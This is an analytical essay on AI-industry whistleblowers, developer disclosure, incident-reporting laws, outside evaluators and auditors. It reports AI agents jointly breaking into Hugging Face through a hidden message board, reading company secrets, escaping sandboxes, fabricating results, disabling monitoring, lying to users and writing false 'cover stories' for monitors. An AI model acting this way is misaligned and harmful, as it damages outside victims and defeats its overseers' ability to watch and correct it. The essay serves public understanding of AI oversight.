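The 88 cases aren't a random sample of warnings, so they don't show that 95% of warnings are true. Most came from a few authors who believed that governments regulate too much, so they are critics' favourite examples of false alarms. It is striking that so few held up. The 95% figure also includes unsettled cases as "not false". If we count only the real risks and the four false alarms, about one in eight was false.

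The definition also excludes the false alarms that matter most for judging a whistleblower. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but larger studies found none. Health authorities never restricted the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm, even though many British parents stopped vaccinating their children. By the same rule, a mistaken warning from an AI employee wouldn't count if the government sensibly ignored it.

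The Madoff case has a similar bias. We know about Markopolos because Madoff confessed. Someone may have sent the SEC an equally long and confident complaint about an honest fund manager, but it would not have led to a Senate hearing. Beri and Baker's sample includes Markopolos, one of its few outsiders, because he became famous.

To learn how often warnings from AI employees are right, researchers would need to record every warning when it is made, including those that attract no attention, and check it a few years later. The survey of internal auditors came closer to this than the other two records because it covered all the complaints the auditors had received, including those unknown outside the company.

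## What happened to AI employees who warned the public

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, has compiled the closest thing to a register of such warnings. It found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and had published accounts of 22 of them by March 2026. In all six cases with named whistleblowers, the warning affected the company, if only by drawing public scrutiny, and two of the six warnings significantly influenced new laws. AIWI works from public information and did not ask the companies for their side. Like other collections of known whistleblowers, its collection leaves out warnings that nobody noticed.

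The best-known warnings came after that list ended, in the autumn of 2026. An older case, which AIWI leaves out, is the clearest example of an insider misreading a system.

### Blake Lemoine

Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, a conversational system that Google had not yet opened to the public, to check whether it would use discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient, able to experience feelings such as fear or joy. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this. Two senior colleagues looked into his claim and disagreed. He then found a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to congressional staff and the press. Nitasha Tiku told his story in the Washington Post that June, in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*.

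Unlike most insiders, Lemoine could show people his evidence. He published a long transcript in which LaMDA wrote that being turned off would be like death. LaMDA also wrote that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, although it had no family. Most AI researchers who commented thought the transcript was no evidence of sentience. A model trained on human writing can write fluently about fear whether or not it feels any, so what it writes is weak evidence either way.

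Lemoine had combined parts of several conversations, and one of his early questions assumed that LaMDA wanted more people to know it was sentient. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine told her that it had behaved like a robot because she had treated it like one. But if LaMDA gave each questioner the answer that person seemed to expect, its statements about itself were very weak evidence of whether it was sentient, including the ones that had convinced him.

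Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June and dismissed him in July for breaking its rules on confidential information. It said that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, and that Google had examined Lemoine's claims extensively and found them wholly unfounded. It added that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else making similar claims. With so many people talking to a persuasive chatbot, one false alarm is unsurprising. The story attracted worldwide attention but appears to have led to no official action.

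Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Nobody has a test that could prove LaMDA had no experiences, so his conclusion can't be ruled out, but his argument for it failed. He was sincere, and he lost his job after going public. However, his access only let him see what LaMDA wrote, which gave him no advantage in judging whether there was any experience behind the words. He told Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist.

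### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In that work he would have seen how quickly training methods were improving, but he probably learned less about the results of safety tests.

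Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, because researchers who could see the dangers carried on for fear that a competitor would move faster. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not claim this work was fake. Coxon also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to carry on despite the dangers.

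Nearly all of Coxon's warning was judgement. He published no document or test result and described no incident that wasn't already public. His one factual claim, about what his colleagues believed, was easy to check. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making models act as people intend, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

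Hubinger's reply confirmed that at least one senior person shared the fear, but not that most staff did. His ten-year timeframe also runs until 2036, well past the date Coxon gave. Amodei had already expressed the general concern in 2025, when he said he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

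Coxon came closest to revealing something new on 13 November. He said that a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors had been an important factor in his decision to leave, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). The slide uses a multiplier to show how much improved methods have reduced the computing power needed for pretraining. A multiplier of four means that Anthropic can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. The curve covers July 2024 to October 2026, so Coxon presumably saw an earlier version before he left. He read the curve as faster than exponential and said that Anthropic could already retrain Mythos with a fraction of the original computing power.

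But the chart's vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote the points are internal approximations for illustration only. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought this left the chart without content. A former Anthropic employee replied that such footnotes are routine legal wording and that people should take the chart seriously. Coxon maintained that the curve was alarming and said he wished he could give the absolute figures, but he would not break his confidentiality agreement.

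Coxon's resignation posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Mint, and two employees still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Politicians responded more widely than they had to earlier warnings from AI staff, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and Republicans joined them. Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. Some lawmakers were responding to the summer's incidents at least as much as to Coxon. Senator Josh Hawley's letter to OpenAI that week, for instance, was about the Hugging Face break-in.

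Neither company answered Coxon directly. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company would keep testing its models aggressively and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and the heads of several competitors agreed with him.

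President Trump rejected those calls two days later. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The question is reasonable, but it has more than one answer. People usually find a statement more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. A sceptic could reply that the leaders expect rules that would hurt smaller competitors more. Neither answer helps much in judging Coxon, who wasn't running a company.

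Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked Jacob Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Three of the companies agreed to come only after her office warned that it could subpoena them. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers part of any fines the authorities recover from AI companies.

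Coxon left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, NDTV reported in *I Like Money, Bro*. The company went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion. He kept his OpenAI shares and has not disclosed their value. When a Stanford professor asked him on 9 November why he didn't give them up, he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. A few days later, after much ridicule, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

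The ridicule was partly misplaced. Keeping the shares made Coxon look less selfless, but it also gave him a financial reason to play down the danger from OpenAI's products, and he still warned people about it. He also admitted to the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have done more good by staying to work on safety.

His main prediction, which he gave to the news agency AFP, was that AI might compress decades of research into months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. It is too early to check this. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports his prediction that progress would speed up but is still far short of decades of research in months.

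### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the end of September 2026 and published the essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic on 3 October. In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, including Astra's. Few people were better placed to see how OpenAI turned its test results into public documents.

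Robinson objected to a culture of extreme confidence more than to any particular model. He argued that this culture leads people to assume they can solve problems as they arise. OpenAI releases a system, finds what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Robinson thought this made regular failures inevitable, and that the failures grew as models became more capable, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to ensure that much more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them.

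The published extracts contain no internal documents, but one of his statements can be checked. He said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. OpenAI could rebut this by naming such staff. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that the company's published statement instead emphasised its work with outside evaluators, better monitoring, and its willingness to pause training or hold back models.

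OpenAI employees were divided. Joshua Achiam called the core of the critique correct and described Robinson as a sober colleague who had not arrived with fixed views about extinction. Another employee, who posts as roon, responded to a related criticism by calling iterative deployment a massive success. He argued that if further scaling has become too dangerous, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these exchanges, agreed with Robinson about the culture but thought his remedies would be too weak for a system much more intelligent than people.

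Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone. The firm may partly explain how widely his argument spread, but it does not affect whether the argument is right. It is unclear how much he gave up in pay or shares.

The events of the summer fit Robinson's description quite well. In July OpenAI's responders repaired a flaw and restarted the tests within days, without asking what the agents' behaviour showed about the models. But on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests. A company that cared only about launches would not have done that, though a last-minute cancellation is also compatible with Robinson's view that OpenAI finds its problems late.

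### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October. They spoke publicly only afterwards, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI punished them for internal criticism and for their contact with outside evaluators.

All three worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable. Before joining OpenAI, he and Korbak had led the 2025 paper on that subject, which Wang co-authored.

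The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs that let a model reason at length without writing down its steps. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

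On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

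They published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to go ahead with its plans for outside monitors. OpenAI replied the next day with a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full.

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Safety concerns and contact with outside evaluators | Violations of clear policies on sensitive information |
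| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They handled some outside approved procedures |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Nobody had approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang had asked to lose her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
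| Explanation | They received nothing in writing about what they had mishandled | It generally keeps individual employment matters private |

OpenAI had good reason to investigate. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and somebody appeared to have described one to a reporter. Anthropic is also cautious about sharing designs, and its agreement to give METR staff nearly the same access as employees excludes model architectures. Investigators can't rule out a leak by reading messages that have been automatically deleted. OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. It praised their contributions and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

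The researchers' side is also plausible. Talking to METR was Korbak's job. If careful employees use disappearing messages as often as leakers do, finding them on a phone is not evidence that its owner is a leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed, and they report different explanations. Korbak understood the problem to be how he had communicated with METR, while Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

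Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have used an unapproved channel without leaking anything, and managers may have been less forgiving because these employees had been pressing them for months. Balesni has suggested a more innocent explanation, a badly run investigation combined with "paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An independent reviewer with the investigation file could probably settle much of this without publishing secrets.

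In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, according to the Free Press Journal. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. California's SB 53 would not settle the newer dispute in the researchers' favour, because it protects reports to the authorities or to people in the company with power to act, and Greenblatt was neither.

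Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them.

The letter also describes an internal warning. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not keeping a proper watch on its newest models while it tested them. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep releases on schedule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers took this account from the New York Times and complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in an earlier reply to Casar. If the account is accurate,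 the employees had identified the right weakness. OpenAI later extended its monitoring to the kind of testing they had described.

The dismissed researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but in November it named METR as one of four groups that would work inside the company. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. Nobody has measured this, and people who are afraid are unlikely to answer a survey truthfully.

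### From one voice to many

Employees had begun to speak as a group before Coxon resigned. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. Hindustan Times describes what seems to be the same letter, which Wang and other staff at major AI developers signed over the summer. The signatories called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. They presented no new evidence about a model, and the letter drew much less attention than Coxon's posts did in September.

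Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, has gathered video testimonies. People who speak on camera are easier to assess than unnamed sources, because viewers can find out where they worked and what they said before. But as with signatures, viewers also need to know how many people the organisers approached and how many declined. The interviews with prominent former AI employees that New York Magazine published that autumn have the same limitation.

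The largest group to speak out did so anonymously. In her Axios report of 24 November, Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that the companies' unreleased models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning altogether, or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

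These claims are much more specific than Coxon's, but Mills gave no test records or measurements to support them, and none of the sources gave a name. Readers can't tell how often a model escaped control, in what kind of test, or whether safeguards were switched off. The two dozen sources may not all have been employees, because Mills spoke to people both inside and outside the companies. Some may have been repeating what the same few colleagues had told them.

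Mills may have seen evidence she couldn't publish, and a reporter who hears the same account from many people can compare the details. Anonymity is also understandable, since OpenAI had inspected employees' phones less than two months earlier.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson denied that the models were hard to control.

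Other statements support parts of the report. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one case, Astra lied to the user about it, The Hans India reports. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He asked Congress to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, and to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. Hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. These statements make it more credible that the companies are struggling to control their models, but they don't confirm that any particular model was impossible to contain.

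Casar responded to the Axios report by saying that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. No hearing with the employees appears to have taken place by early December. That week, senators questioned Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia about a suspected Chinese spy. AP expected that Democrats would have a better chance of passing AI rules after taking control of Congress in January, but would still find it difficult because Trump opposes anything he thinks would hold the industry back.

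### Why some warnings drew more attention

The table sets the cases side by side, including the two employees whose warning stayed inside OpenAI.

| Who warned | Evidence shown to the public | Known cost | Main reaction | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine | A long transcript | His job | Rejection by most experts | The transcript does not support his claim |
| Two OpenAI employees | None at the time | Unknown | Executives put speed first | The later attack supports them |
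| Coxon | None, then comments on a company's chart | Unvested Anthropic shares | Over 100 million views, statements by lawmakers, Trump's rejection | Colleagues share his fear, but his prediction is untested |
| Robinson | His own experience | His job, by choice | Support and criticism from OpenAI staff | The summer's events fit his account fairly well |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni | Their account of the dismissals | Their jobs | A letter from 20 members of Congress | Reasons still in dispute |
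| Axios's sources | None | Unknown | Calls for hearings | Partial support from the companies' own statements |

Employees who presented more evidence did not get more public attention. Coxon reached the most people while presenting almost no evidence. Lemoine published more than anyone else, but what he published persuaded people that he was wrong. The two OpenAI employees seem to have been right about something important, but the public did not hear about it until after the attack.

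Rank doesn't explain the differences well either. Robinson had overseen a dozen safety reports, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Seniority may still have helped Coxon indirectly, through Hubinger's reply. Without that reply, Anthropic could have described Coxon as a recent recruit who didn't speak for his colleagues.

Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk in 2024 and drew a considerable response, but a smaller one than Coxon did. Coxon's posts had also spread worldwide long before the argument over his OpenAI shares. Judging by that argument, people seem to care about sacrifice mainly as a test of character, once they are already listening. The number of people who speak out hasn't been decisive so far, since Coxon alone had more effect than the 13 signatories of "Right to Warn" or the many employees behind the July letter.

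The incidents of the summer are the best single explanation for why people were ready to believe Coxon's warning. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned. People had just learned that hundreds of agents had worked together to break into a company, so a warning about losing control of AI sounded more plausible than it would have in 2024. The findings, which Coxon described as a moment of shock, also helped prompt his warning.

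Incidents alone can't explain lawmakers' reaction to Coxon, because Robinson wrote after the same events and they seem to have reacted less to him. He opened his essay by admitting that resigning from an AI company in protest had become a cliché. Coxon's warning may have received more attention because it came early, because its blunt language fitted into a post, or because a few influential people happened to share it.

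Zvi Mowshowitz calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had kept to themselves once they see others do so. Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much such a process can depend on chance. Suppose 100 employees all privately agree. One will speak regardless, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. If the employee who needed one example needs two instead, nobody follows the first person, who appears to be alone in their view. The two workforces are almost identical, so the number of people who speak is a poor guide to how many agreed beforehand.

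Half a dozen cases are enough to disprove a simple rule, such as that the best evidence gets the most attention, but too few to show how much each cause contributed. Five yes-or-no factors allow 32 combinations, and the real cases cover only a few. The later cases also depended on the earlier ones. A better test would compare Coxon's posts with similar resignation posts from the same months that hardly anyone read. Two other researchers, who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spoke out in the same week as Coxon, and far fewer people know their names.

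## How else the public would find out

As far as anyone can tell, the public learned of the 2026 incidents from developers, victims and outside researchers, not from whistleblowers. In most of those cases, an AI agent had already affected someone outside the company. The public would find it much harder to learn about a dangerous model that has harmed no outsider and that its developer may never sell.

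### What developers publish themselves

A developer can report on its own model sooner and in more detail than anyone else, because it has the evidence and needs no permission. Developers have disclosed some problems that outsiders could hardly have discovered. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) counts at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The accidents affected three models, and Anthropic said it didn't know how much the one involving Mythos Preview had changed that model's reasoning.

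The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The company may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

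Outsiders can check whether a company keeps its public promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. If the accusation is right, the group noticed the omission only because OpenAI had said what it would publish. The law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

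SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models that a developer deploys, which means making them available to a third party for use. Lending a model to an outside tester doesn't count. The developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for developers' disclosures and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

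Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Those six weeks could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report on internal use that would cover both models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them. For each threat, the company would present evidence about the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

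| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on its own | Test results in hacking and AI research; how much of its reasoning people can read | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched; misconduct during internal use | Its permissions; the share of known bad behaviour that monitors catch |
| An employee misuses the model | How much more it helps with weapons than public models do | Background checks; breaches of security rules | How many people have access, including to helpful-only versions |

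A company would update the report within 14 days if it started to use a riskier model that undermined its earlier safety argument, or after a serious, unforeseen incident. Otherwise it would report every three months. For Mythos Preview, a 14-day deadline would have fallen on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. The company would also have to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain any evidence it left out.

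If OpenAI had followed this proposal in the spring of 2026, its report would have had to include the agents' hidden message board, because the proposal covers even minor signs of misbehaviour. The company would also have had to describe which activities it monitored, which might have revealed how little it watched its research runs. But a report can include only what its writers know, and news of the message board was slow to reach OpenAI's leaders.

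Another weakness of the proposal is that its standard would loosen as public AI systems became more dangerous, because a company would need to show only that internal use adds little risk beyond what those systems already pose. Delaney and colleagues also acknowledge that reports are of limited value if regulators lack the capacity to assess them, and they would send most of the material on employees only to the regulator.

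### Reports that the law requires

Besides publishing regular summaries, developers have a legal duty to report certain incidents. California's rules have applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report, and its code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines for the companies that have signed it, which Meta has refused to do.

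| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Much the same as in California | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
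| Recipient | Cal OES; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly reports by the office | No general duty to publish |
| Unreleased models | Yes | Probably | Disputed |

Suppose a company uses a model only for its own research, and the model breaks into a delivery firm's network. The model copies customer records and causes $5 million in damage, but nobody is hurt.

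SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack on the delivery firm does not fit any of them. It caused $5 million in damage, far below the law's $1 billion threshold for harm from a catastrophic risk. Two of the other kinds, loss of control of a model and tampering with or theft of its weights, count only if someone is injured or killed.

The remaining kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model had disguised its traffic to fool the company's monitors, the company might have had to report it, but would have been the first to judge whether the risk was "materially" higher. If the model had instead attacked a hospital and a patient had died, the company would clearly have had to report it, even though it had never released the model.

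The answer would probably be the same in New York, because Delaney and colleagues describe the text of the two laws as substantially identical. It is less clear in Europe. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Act's duties apply once a company has placed a model on the market. Delaney and colleagues think the rules arguably cover internal use, since the code counts a developer's own use of a model as use. If so, the company would have five days to send a first report, the code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

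The Hugging Face attack tested these rules in practice. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. Mission Local, which published the article, adds that the law also didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one involving the German wiki. KQED says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the law's text is narrower. It applies to deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and ExploitGym's designers built it to measure hacking, not deception of the developer. European rules may not have covered the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack, but about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so OpenAI might still have been required to file a report there.

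California's deadline is also counted from when the company discovers the incident. A company that took nine days to recognise that its own model had carried out an attack, as OpenAI did, could lawfully report it 24 days after the attack began.

No incident report or internal-use summary under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers a confidential portal for submitting them and lists no filings. CalMatters (2025) reports that people can't obtain incident reports through public records requests, and that the governor and legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and this could be true even if the first yearly summary in 2027 lists no incidents.

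Even OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) on putting the law into practice, says California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A lower threshold would help, but the public would still see only a yearly summary.

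### Outside evaluators and the terms they accept

An outside evaluator can tell the public about unreleased models before they harm anyone. METR did so in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped their sandboxes or made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

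Anyone who read the report in May could therefore have known that this behaviour was not confined to one developer. Taking part together may also have made it easier for each company to be frank, since none would be the only one to look bad. But all four volunteered, and a company with more to hide could have declined. We also can't judge how common such incidents are from the 44 reported unless we know how many runs the companies searched.

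After an incident, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It got much less for the Hugging Face investigation. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover. Wijk and colleagues explain that the terms left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

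The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not run the experimental model behind most of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after gaps in the data became apparent.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The researchers stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. Readers can therefore tell whether the researchers thought the missing information mattered, even though they can't see it. One of the noted gaps concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the experimental model.

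Some readers objected to calling this an independent investigation, because OpenAI had set the limits, supplied the computing credits and could refuse access next time. Others thought the researchers should have withdrawn publicly when they found that the agents' cooperation had begun before the period they were studying in detail. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and described the limits of their work at length. They think bringing in outsiders early is very valuable and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

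The critics are right about the scope, because the public still has no outside account of why OpenAI took so long to notice. But the researchers published facts that embarrassed the company, such as the number of agents that joined the attack. If they had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's version. Next time, a public refusal might be better if the company needs the evaluator's approval enough to offer better terms.

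### Embedded evaluators and auditors

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months, so they can notice a problem before it becomes an incident. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to take them on, and OpenAI said it would match the promise. By November, four groups had started work at OpenAI and METR had started at Anthropic. The pledges are voluntary, and the public learns only what the agreements allow the evaluators to publish.

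Auditors usually have the narrower task of checking whether a company has followed its own rules or the law. SB 53 doesn't require them. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois passed the first American law that does. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a blog commentary, reports that California's governor signed two bills in September that set up a state framework for independent AI auditing. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor for each company. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

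The commentary criticises these remedies for covering procedures rather than the engineering that failed in July, such as sandbox design. That is partly unfair, since an auditor could check a sandbox if the rules required it. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its safety framework won't find a danger that the framework leaves out.

How truthfully auditors report depends heavily on who pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers then assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people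 repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories polluted less.

Governments could arrange AI audits in the same way, but few people have the necessary skills, and many of them move between the organisations involved. For example, one person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined Cal OES.

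### Victims

An outside victim doesn't need the developer's consent to speak publicly. It has its own computer logs, hasn't signed the developer's confidentiality agreements and often has customers to warn. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. It could describe in detail what the agents had done on its servers, but it couldn't study the model they ran on or find out how OpenAI had trained that model.

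The more organisations a model harms, the harder it is to keep the harm quiet. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by late September. If each of 100 victims independently had a 2% chance of both noticing such activity unaided and telling the public, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Even a serious danger has no outside victim to report it if it stays inside the company. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents also read 956 of the company's own stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown this, and the public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it.

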